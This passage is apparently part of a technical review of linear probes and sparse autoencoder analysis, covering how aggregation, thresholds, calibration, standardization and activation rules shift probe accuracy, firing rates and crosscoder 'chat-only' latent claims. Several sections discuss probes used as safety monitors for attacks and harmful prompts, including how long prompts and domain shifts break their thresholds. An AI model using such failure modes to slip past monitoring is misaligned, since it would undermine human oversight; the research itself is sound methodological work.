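After the switch from attention to a maximum, the false-alarm rate rose with prompt length, from 1.88% on short prompts to 43.97% on long ones. If the short prompts had 10,000 tokens each, which is probably an overestimate, the long prompts would be 90 times as long, and independent scores would produce a false-alarm rate of 82%. The measured rate is about half that, so scores within a prompt are far from independent, but length still caused most of the false alarms on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues had chosen the thresholds on short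 validation texts, so the thresholds didn't account for the effect of length.

The rows differ in probe weights as well as scoring rules, because for each row Kramár and colleagues trained 100 probes from different random starts, kept the one with the lowest validation error, and chose its threshold separately. Results with a maximum also varied a lot. With 20 heads instead of ten, a probe that used the maximum in both training and scoring raised false alarms on 82% of long harmless prompts. The safest reading is that the windowed designs performed well under either scoring rule with ten heads, while a plain maximum gave unpredictable results.

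The direct remedy is to train on long prompts. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.34% of long attacks and had a false alarm rate of 1.17% on long prompts, but training took 22 times the resources. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a windowed probe for further work.

The same kind of switch does much less harm on ordinary datasets, where the training and test texts are alike. For probes on Gemma 2 9B, scoring with a maximum instead of windows lowered AUROC, a standard measure of ranking, from 0.979 to 0.976 with 10 heads and from 0.978 to 0.970 with 20.

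### A direction from the last token

A probe trained on one token position may also do worse at others. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted probe directions to the last token of each text, then scored new texts both by the last token and by the highest score of any token. They tested truthfulness and sentiment on three models. AUROC was 0.957 to 0.983 with the last token and 0.043 to 0.101 lower with the maximum, and all six drops were statistically significant.

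A new threshold can't fix this, because the scores now rank the texts in a different order. Sadeghi and Becker explain that activations at earlier tokens have a different average and spread, so the direction that separates true from false at the end of an answer may not do so in the middle. When they averaged each text's activations and fitted a new direction to the averages, rather than reusing the last-token direction on every token, truthfulness scores fell by at most 0.016 and sentiment scores rose slightly. They did not fit a direction to all token positions, so their results leave open how well taking the maximum score over tokens would work with a probe trained for it.

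### Ranking and thresholds

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Chance level is 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay at 1 even when a fixed threshold misclassifies many texts. Suppose texts with the property score 3 and 4, texts without it score 1 and 2, and the threshold is 2.5. If new data adds 2 to every score, AUROC is still 1, but both texts without the property now exceed the threshold.

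*Beyond AUROC* (2026) calls the second matter calibration transfer. It fixes the detector, sets a threshold for an intended false-alarm rate on one set of harmless texts, and measures the actual rate on another. Several recent studies give figures:

- *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted a direction and a threshold in each of 20 domains and tried every pair. AUROC was 0.952 within domains and 0.943 across them. A threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gave a median of 7% elsewhere, but 26–31% at the 95th percentile.
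- In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), a 5% threshold from one set of harmless prompts gave 27% false alarms on XSTest, whose safe prompts superficially resemble unsafe ones. For a probe transferred from another model the figure was 31%.
- *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a threshold that 10% of positions in general training text exceed. The share was 3.8% on answers full of numbers and 12.7% on chat instructions.

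The median of 7% suggests that a carried-over threshold often works tolerably well. But nobody can tell from the original data whether a new domain will be typical or have 30% false alarms. A sample of harmless texts from the new domain is enough to find out, without any examples of the property itself.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives a result that can be used to choose the size of that sample. Take m harmless texts and use the r-th highest score as the threshold. The false-alarm rate, which is the probability that a new harmless text scores above the threshold, depends on which texts were sampled. At worst, it follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, with a mean of r/(m + 1). If the threshold is the highest score (r = 1), the chance that the true false-alarm rate is above α is at most (1 − α)^m. To be 95% sure of a rate below 1%, one needs 299 harmless texts, and for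 0.1% one needs 2,995. The guarantee requires independent texts from the same distribution as the new ones, so it doesn't hold for 299 tokens from one document, or for short texts if the probe takes a maximum over long ones.

A probe can also have a high AUROC but detect poorly at the threshold that matters. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUROC above 0.91 but found only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the best language-model classifier they tried found 55%. The probe did much better at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%. Those rates would be unacceptable if each alarm blocked a user, but may be fine if an alarm only sends the text to a slower check.

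When a probe ranks examples poorly, changing its threshold isn't enough, and the developer needs a new probe or a different method. The five probes in *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test but 0.701 to 0.860 on a set called Twin-70. Choosing new thresholds on matched training pairs still left a high error rate.

How much a probe's performance drops also depends on how the test data differ from the training data. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell correct from incorrect medical answers in textbook style. On average, AUROC fell by about 0.10 when they rewrote the same facts in other styles, by 0.03 for new medical specialties, and by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other exam collections. The style figure somewhat understates the drop,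 because they picked the model's best layer separately for each style but kept the layer fixed for the other collections.

### Scores as probabilities

A probe's score after the sigmoid can be read as a probability only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that the property is present in about 80% of the texts to which it assigns 0.8, and likewise for other values. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting texts into bins by predicted probability and averaging the gap between the prediction and the actual share of texts with the property in each bin. Mishra and colleagues describe an error below 0.05 as generally good and found the raw scores of their probes severely miscalibrated.

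A common fix, Platt scaling, fits a logistic curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. As long as the curve rises, the texts stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. But the curve is specific to the data used to fit it. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, the calibration error after Platt scaling was 0.023 within a domain and 0.156 in other domains.

The probe's calibration also depends on the aggregation rule. In the example with one token scoring 4 among 99 zeros, the sigmoid gives 0.51 for the mean and 0.98 for the maximum. If the developer trained the probe to predict labels from mean scores, the 0.98 isn't a calibrated probability, and the developer has to fit a new curve to the maximum scores to get one.

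McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes mostly underestimated the stakes, with large differences between datasets. They wanted a language model to reassess the texts the probes were least certain about. A calibrated probe is least certain at a score of 0.5, but theirs weren't calibrated, so they chose the texts nearest the median score instead. This suited their test sets, half of which were high-stakes by construction. If only 1% of real conversations are high-stakes, the median falls well within the low-stakes ones, and the texts near it may not be uncertain.

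### Keeping the training mean and variance

Many probe pipelines standardize activations by subtracting each entry's mean over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this, regularization penalizes the use of smaller entries more heavily. An entry that is ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect, and because regularization usually penalizes the sum of the squared weights, its penalty is a hundred times larger. Not all pipelines standardize, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) chooses whether to do so based on AUROC on other domains.

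Scale can differ greatly between models. In the layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance of an entry within one class was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. Typical deviations were therefore about 0.1 in Llama and 63 to 84 in Gemma, so a regularization strength set in raw units for one model can't be reused for the other.

An analyst can fold the training means and standard deviations into the probe's weights, as with SAEs, or apply them to each new activation. It is a mistake to recompute them from the data under analysis. Suppose one entry of an activation is about 12 with the property and 8 without it. The training mean is 10, the standard deviation is 2, and the probe flags standardized values above 0. A new batch contains only texts without the property, half with a value of 7.5 and half with 8.5. With the training statistics, both values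 standardize to below 0, so the probe flags none of the texts. With statistics recomputed from the batch, the mean is 8, so the probe wrongly flags the half with a value of 8.5.

| Statistics | 7.5 becomes | 8.5 becomes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| From training (mean 10, deviation 2) | −1.25 | −0.75 | none |
| From the new batch (mean 8, deviation 0.5) | −1 | 1 | half |

Standardizing a batch by its own mean makes each entry of x average 0 over the batch, so the average score w · x + b is always b. The probe can then no longer detect that one batch contains more of the property than another. A text's score also depends on the other texts in the batch, as with BatchTopK.

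Recomputing the mean can help when a new system prompt moves all activations by the same amount, because subtracting the new mean removes the shift. But this works only if the new batch has about the same proportion of texts with the property as the training data, and an analyst usually doesn't know whether it does.

If every activation is too large by the same factor, the texts keep their ranking and AUROC doesn't change, but more of them may score above 0. Suppose two texts have w · x equal to 3 and 1, and b = −2. Their scores are 1 and −1, so only one is above 0. With activations 2.5 times too large, the scores become 5.5 and 0.5, and both are above 0. Omitting standardization can reorder the texts, and so change AUROC, because each entry of the activation vector then has a different error. Suppose both weights are 1, the means are 0, and the two entries have standard deviations of 1 and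 100. Texts with activations (5, 0) and (0, 50) should score 5 and 0.5, but the raw activations give 5 and 50.

Scaling also depends on aggregation, because averaged activations vary less than those of single tokens. If single-token activations have a standard deviation of 2, averages over 100 independent tokens have a standard deviation of 0.2. A developer who computes the scaling statistics from averages but then scores single tokens, perhaps to take their maximum, divides by a number ten times too small. Tokens in a real text are correlated, so the factor would be smaller than ten, but ordinary tokens would still have extreme values after scaling.

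Per-token normalization needs no stored statistics, but it discards the length of each vector. Tillman and Mossing scaled each activation to length 1 before averaging and found this much worse than probing the last token. They changed both the tokens and the scaling, so the result doesn't show which change hurt performance.

### Probes on SAE latents

A probe can also take an SAE's latents as input. Training and scoring can then differ in one more way, because each can use either a latent's pre-activation or its value after the activation rule.

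*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) encodes the last token of each text with an SAE, selects the latents whose average differs most between texts with and without the property, and fits a probe to those latents. Tillman and Mossing select latents in the same way, typically 1,000 of them, but their main method first takes each latent's maximum over all tokens. They use the same procedure in training and scoring. Taking the maximum clearly helped with latents but hurt with raw activations. Each entry of a raw activation mixes many features, so its highest value in a text has no clear meaning.

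They then repeated the test with pre-activations and found no substantial difference. There is a simple reason to expect this. Their SAE runs with a threshold θ in analysis, and for a latent with scores z_1 to z_n in a text,

max f_t = max z_t if max z_t > θ, and otherwise 0

The two versions therefore differ only on latents that stay inactive (below θ) throughout the text. The activation rule matters more for a single token, where only about 64 of half a million latents are active. For sentiment, where the last token seems to carry most of the signal, a probe on that token's pre-activations did about as well as one on the raw activation.

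The one-latent probes of Gao and colleagues also use pre-activations, but to judge the SAE itself. The score for each property is the lowest cross-entropy

−E[ y log σ(w z_i + b) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w z_i + b)) ]

over all latents i, weights w and constants b. Here y is 1 if the property is present and 0 if not, σ is the sigmoid, and a lower value is better. For a property present in half the examples, guessing gives 0.69. TopK SAEs generally did better than ReLU SAEs, and on GPT-4 the results improved throughout training although the SAE never sees the labels. On GPT-2 small, results improved and then worsened as k rose. TopK doesn't act on the pre-activations, so this effect of k must come from how k shapes the encoder during training.

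A good probe result doesn't show that the latent is active when the property is present. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 1.2 to 1.5 on tokens with the property and 0.1 to 0.6 on tokens without it, but it must be about 2 to pass TopK on any of them. The pre-activations separate the two groups perfectly, but the latent is zero on every token after TopK, so a probe on that value would do no better than chance. The weight w can also be negative, in which case the latent's pre-activation is high when the property is absent.

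Searching a large dictionary adds a risk of lucky matches. With ten examples of each class, a latent with random scores has a 2 in 184,756 chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other. Among 16 million such latents, about 173 would do so. Larger datasets make this far less likely, and scoring the chosen latent on fresh examples shows whether its match was luck.

Pre-activations can also make a sparse code look worse than it is. In the earlier example with three overlapping directions, the second latent had the same pre-activation on two inputs, but TopK with k = 1 kept it on only one of them. A probe can therefore tell those inputs apart from the sparse code but not from the pre-activation. Someone who wants to know what the code contains should fit the probe after the activation rule, using the same rule and threshold as the rest of the analysis.

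## How the activation rule changes claims about features

Researchers use SAEs to make claims about a model, for example that a feature is rare, that a text lacks it, or that fine-tuning introduced it. The evidence is usually a record of which latents were on. A different activation rule changes that record even though the model, the text and the SAE's weights stay the same. How much the claim changes depends mainly on how many of a latent's scores lie close to the cut-off.

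### How often a latent fires

Suppose a latent's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The latent fires on 2.3% of tokens when the threshold θ is 0.60 and on 0.6% when θ is 0.75. Raising the threshold by 25% therefore removes 73% of the latent's activations.

The same increase of 0.15 has a larger proportional effect on latents that fire less often:

| θ before | Fires on | θ after | Fires on | Activations lost |
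|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 30.9% | 0.30 | 15.9% | 49% |
| 0.60 | 2.3% | 0.75 | 0.6% | 73% |
| 0.90 | 0.135% | 1.05 | 0.023% | 83% |
| 1.20 | 0.0032% | 1.35 | 0.0003% | 89% |

If a latent's scores are normally distributed and it fires only in the far tail, most of its activations are just above the threshold, because the tail falls off faster the further out it goes. A small change in the threshold can then change the latent's firing rate by a large fraction. But a latent can fire rarely without being this sensitive. If it scores 3 whenever its feature is present and below 0.5 otherwise, every threshold between 0.5 and 3 gives the same firing rate, even if the feature appears only once in a million tokens.

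A latent can fire more or less often than its feature occurs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with 16,384 known artificial features, treats each latent as a classifier for the feature it matches best. It measures precision, the share of the latent's activations where the feature is present, and recall, the share of the feature's occurrences where the latent fires. Suppose a feature is present on 1% of tokens, and the latent's scores average 1.0 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

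| θ | Fires on | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.2% | 91% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 1.4% | 80% | 56% |
| 0.90 | 0.8% | 63% | 83% |

The choice of threshold also affects comparisons between two kinds of text, even when the same rule is applied to both. If the feature is twice as common in the second kind, the latent fires 1.3 times as often there with θ = 0.60 and 1.8 times as often with θ = 0.90. At the lower threshold, false activations occur at nearly the same rate in both kinds of text and hide much of the difference.

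Keeping the average number of active latents (L0) the same when the activation rule changes doesn't preserve each latent's firing rate. Levinson used a separate threshold for each latent, which should preserve these rates better than one shared threshold, because the equal-error-rate procedure balances wrong activations against missed ones for each latent.

### Absent features and dead latents

The claim that a text lacks a feature is even more sensitive to the activation rule, because the latent must be off on every token. Assuming independent tokens, the first latent above is off throughout 10% of 100-token texts with θ = 0.60 and 54% with θ = 0.75. The latent's highest pre-activation in the text helps show whether it came close to the threshold or stayed far below it.

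*SynthSAEBench* counts a latent as dead if it never fires on the evaluation data. Balagansky and colleagues call a latent "almost dead" if it fires less than once per 100,000 tokens. The latent in the last row of the first table drops below that limit, from 3.2 activations per 100,000 tokens to 0.3, although the latent itself has not changed.

Balagansky and colleagues trained three SAE designs at k = 128 and then lowered k. The designs had similar numbers of almost dead latents at 128 and diverged only at 64 and 32. A ranking of SAE designs by dead latents can therefore depend on the k used for the comparison.

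The problem takes another form when an iterative search replaces the encoder. The sparse coding method tested by O'Neill and colleagues left many tiny nonzero values, so they reported the number of active latents at several cut-offs. Their dictionary had no dead directions if any nonzero value counts as active, but a cut-off slightly above zero could give a different count.

### The examples behind an explanation

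To explain a latent, researchers usually give a language model some texts on which the latent fires and ask what the texts have in common. If they choose the strongest examples, moderately changing the threshold doesn't change which texts they choose. In a million tokens, the first latent's 20 highest scores would all be above about 1.2, far above the thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two other sampling methods that deliberately include weak activations. The research group EleutherAI samples from each tenth of a latent's activation range, ordered by strength, and a method called N2G takes up to 16 random nonzero activations. Raising θ from 0.60 to 0.75 removes the lowest seven tenths of the first latent's examples and part of the eighth, and would remove about 12 of 16 random examples. The new sample may suggest a clearer explanation. In the precision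 example, the share of activating tokens that contain the feature rises from 29% to 56%.

The threshold also affects explanation scores. In a detection test, a language model reads an explanation and predicts which new texts activate the latent. A text that falls just below θ counts as a negative, even if it contains the feature. A higher threshold therefore turns some correct predictions into errors, but it also removes false activations that the model couldn't have predicted from the explanation. Which effect is larger will vary between latents.

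Balagansky and colleagues tested a single set of hierarchical SAE weights with 32 and 128 active latents and found almost the same detection score. This is reassuring only for SAEs trained to work at many values of k. They also compared ordinary TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately at 32 and 128, and those trained at 128 tended to be less interpretable. In plain TopK SAEs, they found that the decoder directions of lower-ranked active latents overlap more. Raising k may therefore add latents that partly duplicate those already active, and such latents could be harder to explain.

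### Chat-only latents in two crosscoders

Model diffing, the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's internals, can produce a stronger claim, that a feature exists in one model and not in another. Minder, Dumas and colleagues, in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. They trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of both models, each with 73,728 latents and about 100 active at a time. Each latent's value f_j, and the scaled value v_j that BatchTopK ranks, are:

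f_j = ReLU(e_j^base · h^base + e_j^chat · h^chat + b_j)

v_j = f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

Here h is a model's activation vector, and e_j and d_j are the latent's encoder weights and decoder direction for that model.

The first crosscoder uses an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of all v_j to the loss. It keeps every positive f_j in both training and analysis. The second uses BatchTopK, which keeps f_j in training if v_j is among the n × k highest values in the batch, and in analysis if v_j > θ. Minder and colleagues compute θ by applying Bussmann and colleagues' formula to v_j.

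They classify latents by the relative length of the two directions:

Δ_j = ½ (1 + (‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖))

A latent is "chat-only" if Δ_j is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. By this test, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134.

Minder and colleagues argue that two artifacts of the L1 loss inflate the first number. They call one Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a latent should have a direction of length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, which gives Δ = 0.85. If the penalty shortens both by 0.3, as in the earlier shrinkage calculation, the lengths become 0.7 and 0, Δ rises to 1, and the feature appears to be missing from the base model.

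The other artifact, Latent Decoupling, arises because the L1 penalty can be the same for one shared latent as for a pair of separate ones. A shared latent with value 2 and two directions of length 1 adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent with the same value add 2 + 2 = 4. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, so it favours the shared latent, which uses one, over the pair, which uses two. In the L1 crosscoder, 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents had almost parallel directions. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so not every pair is a single feature split in two.

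To find false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It asks how large a multiple of the latent's chat contribution best fits the base model's activations:

β_j^base = argmin_β Σ ‖β f_j d_j^chat − h^base‖²

The sum runs over tokens. β_j^chat is computed in the same way for the chat model, which gives the ratio ν_j = β_j^base / β_j^chat. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both models. Replacing the activations in the formula with two other targets separates the artifacts. A high ratio on the reconstruction error, computed with the latent left out, indicates Complete Shrinkage. A high ratio on the reconstruction itself indicates Latent Decoupling.

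At a cut-off of 0.6, 2,132 of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents (67.1%) were false, compared with one of BatchTopK's 134 (0.7%). BatchTopK also found a larger number of genuine chat-specific latents. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from each crosscoder, 301 of the BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 of the L1 latents.

The pattern held on other models, with L1 error rates from 49.5% to 98.3% and BatchTopK error rates of up to 13.4%. For two of the five model pairs, a medical and a reasoning fine-tune, BatchTopK found no fine-tuning-only latents, so its 0% error rate there is little evidence of its accuracy.

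Minder and colleagues attribute the difference to the training loss, and an intervention supports this explanation. They added the contributions of chosen latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the original chat model's. With either crosscoder, using all latents closed 78% of the gap over nine early tokens of the reply, so the two had captured similar information. With BatchTopK, the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. With L1, the half with the highest Δ did no better than the other half.

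### What another threshold could do to the crosscoder results

Δ depends only on the lengths of the decoder directions, which are fixed after training, so changing θ can't turn a shared latent into a chat-only one or explain the difference between 3,176 and 134. It could at most affect the counts indirectly, because Minder and colleagues exclude latents that barely fire on validation text.

The threshold does enter Latent Scaling through f_j. Suppose a chat-only latent has 100 strong activations with value 3 and 100 weak ones with value 1. The base model contains the feature, at full strength, on 10 of the strong tokens and 60 of the weak ones. With all activations included,

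ν = (10 × 3² + 60 × 1²) / (100 × 3² + 100 × 1²) = 0.15

If a higher threshold removes the weak activations, ν falls to 90/900 = 0.10. Counting tokens instead would give a much larger drop, from 35% to 10%. The fit weights each token by the square of the latent's value, so weak activations have little effect, and a moderate change in θ should rarely reclassify a latent.

Firing rates are more sensitive to the activation rule. The rule compares θ with v_j, which includes both directions' lengths. If θ = 1.2, a shared latent with two directions of length 1 fires when f_j exceeds 0.6, while a chat-only latent with a single direction of length 1 fires only when f_j exceeds 1.2. If the two latents have the same distribution of f_j, raising θ removes a larger share of the chat-only latent's activations. Differences in how often the two kinds fire therefore partly reflect the different values of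 f_j the rule requires.

The activation rule can also change how a single latent is described. One BatchTopK latent reached 57.1 on a question about when the chat model had been scared and 15.7 on the same question about people in general. A cut-off of 20 on this scale would turn the second value into 0, and the latent would appear to respond only to questions about the model. Another latent reached 52.4 on "What is the current Gold price?" and 0 on "What determines the current Gold price?" The latent's score on the second question could have been just below θ and set to 0, but a modest change in θ would probably still leave a large difference between the two values.

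These effects are inferences from the formulas. Minder and colleagues don't report running a trained crosscoder with a different θ. They did try two other ways of ranking latents in training, one of which selected latents separately for each model, but neither produced more genuine chat-specific latents.

The cut-off of 0.9 on Δ is itself chosen at analysis time. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that a direction almost never reaches length zero in a standard crosscoder, so researchers have to pick out the most extreme latents after training. Its alternative reserves some latents for each model before training and fixes their direction for the other model at exactly zero.

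The value of k in training matters too. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several methods on ten models with deliberately introduced behaviours. A BatchTopK crosscoder with k = 200 found the relevant latents in five models, and one with k = 400 found them in four. Each crosscoder had its own weights, so the difference is an effect of training. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that L0 in training shapes which directions an SAE learns.

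### Paraphrases and the TopK margin

The latents with scores closest to the cut-off are the most likely to switch on or off, whether a change of activation rule moves the cut-off or a paraphrase of the input changes the scores. Testing with paraphrases can therefore help identify which latents are fragile.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues ran such a test on TopK SAEs in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (September 2026). They measured feature sensitivity, the probability that a latent active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and people checked that the meaning had stayed the same. The main SAEs were trained on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using 10 million tokens.

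The study measures closeness to the cut-off in two ways. The top-k margin is the gap between the last score kept and the first one rejected:

m = a_(k) − a_(k+1)

A latent's active margin is its score minus the highest score outside the top k. If k = 2 and the scores are 3.0, 2.0, 1.9 and 0.4, the two active latents have margins of 1.1 and 0.1, and the smaller of these is the top-k margin. If a paraphrase changes the second score to 1.95 and the third to 2.0, the second latent turns off even though its score fell by only 0.05.

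Active margins predicted the switches well. Huang and colleagues sorted about 38,000 cases of an active latent by margin and divided them into eight groups of equal size. These are four of the groups:

| Active margin | Turned off by the paraphrase | Average rank before | Average rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.16 | 94.1% | 120 | 156 |
| 0.56–0.88 | 67.7% | 72 | 99 |
| 1.31–2.10 | 20.3% | 41 | 57 |
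| above 4.47 | 0.6% | 10 | 13 |

They also report an AUROC of 0.728 for predicting switches from the margin at this layer, and 0.747 to 0.850 at six others. The eight groups imply an AUROC of about 0.90, so the two results probably come from different sets of latents.

To find out whether dictionary width or k causes the problem, they trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k. Among rare latents, defined as those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at 64 and 0.497 at 128. Increasing the width from 3,072 to 12,288 changed average sensitivity by at most 0.02. As k rose from 32 to 128, the share of texts with a top-k margin below 0.01 rose from 10% to 54%. In the widest SAEs, reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 over the same range of k, so the SAEs with the best reconstruction had the least stable rare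 latents.

Two details of the design limit how far these numbers generalize. The SAEs were trained on single tokens, but Huang and colleagues measured sensitivity on each text's average activation, so the input changed between training and analysis, and margins on single tokens may differ. The "rare" group also excludes latents that fired on less than 0.5% of tokens, which is too seldom for a stable estimate. In the main SAE, which has 12,288 latents, this excluded about 8,760 of the 11,892 that ever fired.

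### Training latents to keep their rank

The repair that Huang and colleagues propose, pairwise rank stabilization, adds a loss during training. For each latent i that is active on a text x, it looks at the paraphrase x′ and penalizes

[γ − (a_i(x′) − B(x′))]₊

where a_i is the latent's score, B is a smoothed average of the eight highest rejected scores, and γ = 0.01. The brackets mean that negative values count as 0, so the loss acts only when the latent doesn't lead its closest competitors by at least γ.

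On 1,712 new pairs, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, while reconstruction error rose only slightly, from 0.880 to 0.888. Simply widening the gap at the cut-off halved the share of texts with tiny margins, but it also quadrupled reconstruction error and lowered sensitivity.

Better recognition of meaning may not explain all of the gain. In a separate check, retention on the true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but activation on paraphrases of unrelated texts also rose, from 0.452 to 0.507, so most of the improvement coincided with a general rise in activation. When transferred to other models, the method gained 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B but lost 0.8 on Gemma 2 9B.

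Huang and colleagues repeated the margin analysis on a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope, where the margin is the latent's score minus its own threshold. Paraphrasing turned off 61.8% of the active latents nearest their thresholds and 1.5% of those farthest away. JumpReLU latents don't compete with each other, so the same data also show how many a stricter rule would turn off. Raising every threshold by 0.2 would turn off about 10% of the active latents, raising it by 0.55 would turn off 25%, and raising it by 1.4 would turn off half.

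### Measured and inferred effects

Few studies hold an SAE's weights fixed, change only the activation rule, and measure anything besides reconstruction. The table separates results measured this way from inferences based on formulas or examples.

| Claim | Effect of a stricter rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How often a feature occurs | Latents fire less, especially those with many weak scores | Inferred, partly from measured margins |
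| A text lacks a feature | More texts appear to lack it | Inferred |
| A latent is dead | More latents count as dead | Measured by Balagansky and colleagues at lower k |
| Typical examples | Weak examples disappear, the strongest stay | Inferred |
| Quality of an explanation | Almost none in a hierarchical SAE | Measured by Balagansky and colleagues, but not for ordinary SAEs |
| A latent is chat-only | None on the label, probably small on the scaling ratio | Inferred from the formulas |

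There is a little direct evidence on how the activation rule affects sparse probing, which predicts a labelled property from a few latents. In the test by Tillman and Mossing described earlier, removing the rule made no substantial difference when the probe used each latent's maximum value over a text. Studies that replace the encoder with a search also keep the dictionary fixed, but they change the latents' values as well as which latents are selected, so they don't isolate the rule's effect.

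No published comparison appears to cover circuits or steering. Circuit analysis traces how active latents affect one another and the output, so a latent that the activation rule turns off can't appear in the circuit. Elimadi traced circuits with the fixed threshold instead of batch ranking. Steering should be less sensitive to the rule when it only adds a decoder direction to the model's activations. Minder and colleagues scaled the added direction by the latent's maximum activation, which doesn't change when the threshold changes moderately.

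Small effects would be hard to detect with current benchmarks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) re-ran the metrics of SAEBench, a widely used evaluation suite, on the same SAE with different random seeds and found more noise than researchers had assumed. Two metrics failed several checks at their standard settings. Even the most reliable one, a version of sparse probing, separated variants of the same SAE design poorly. A test of two activation rules should therefore run both on the same texts and the same set of several seeds.
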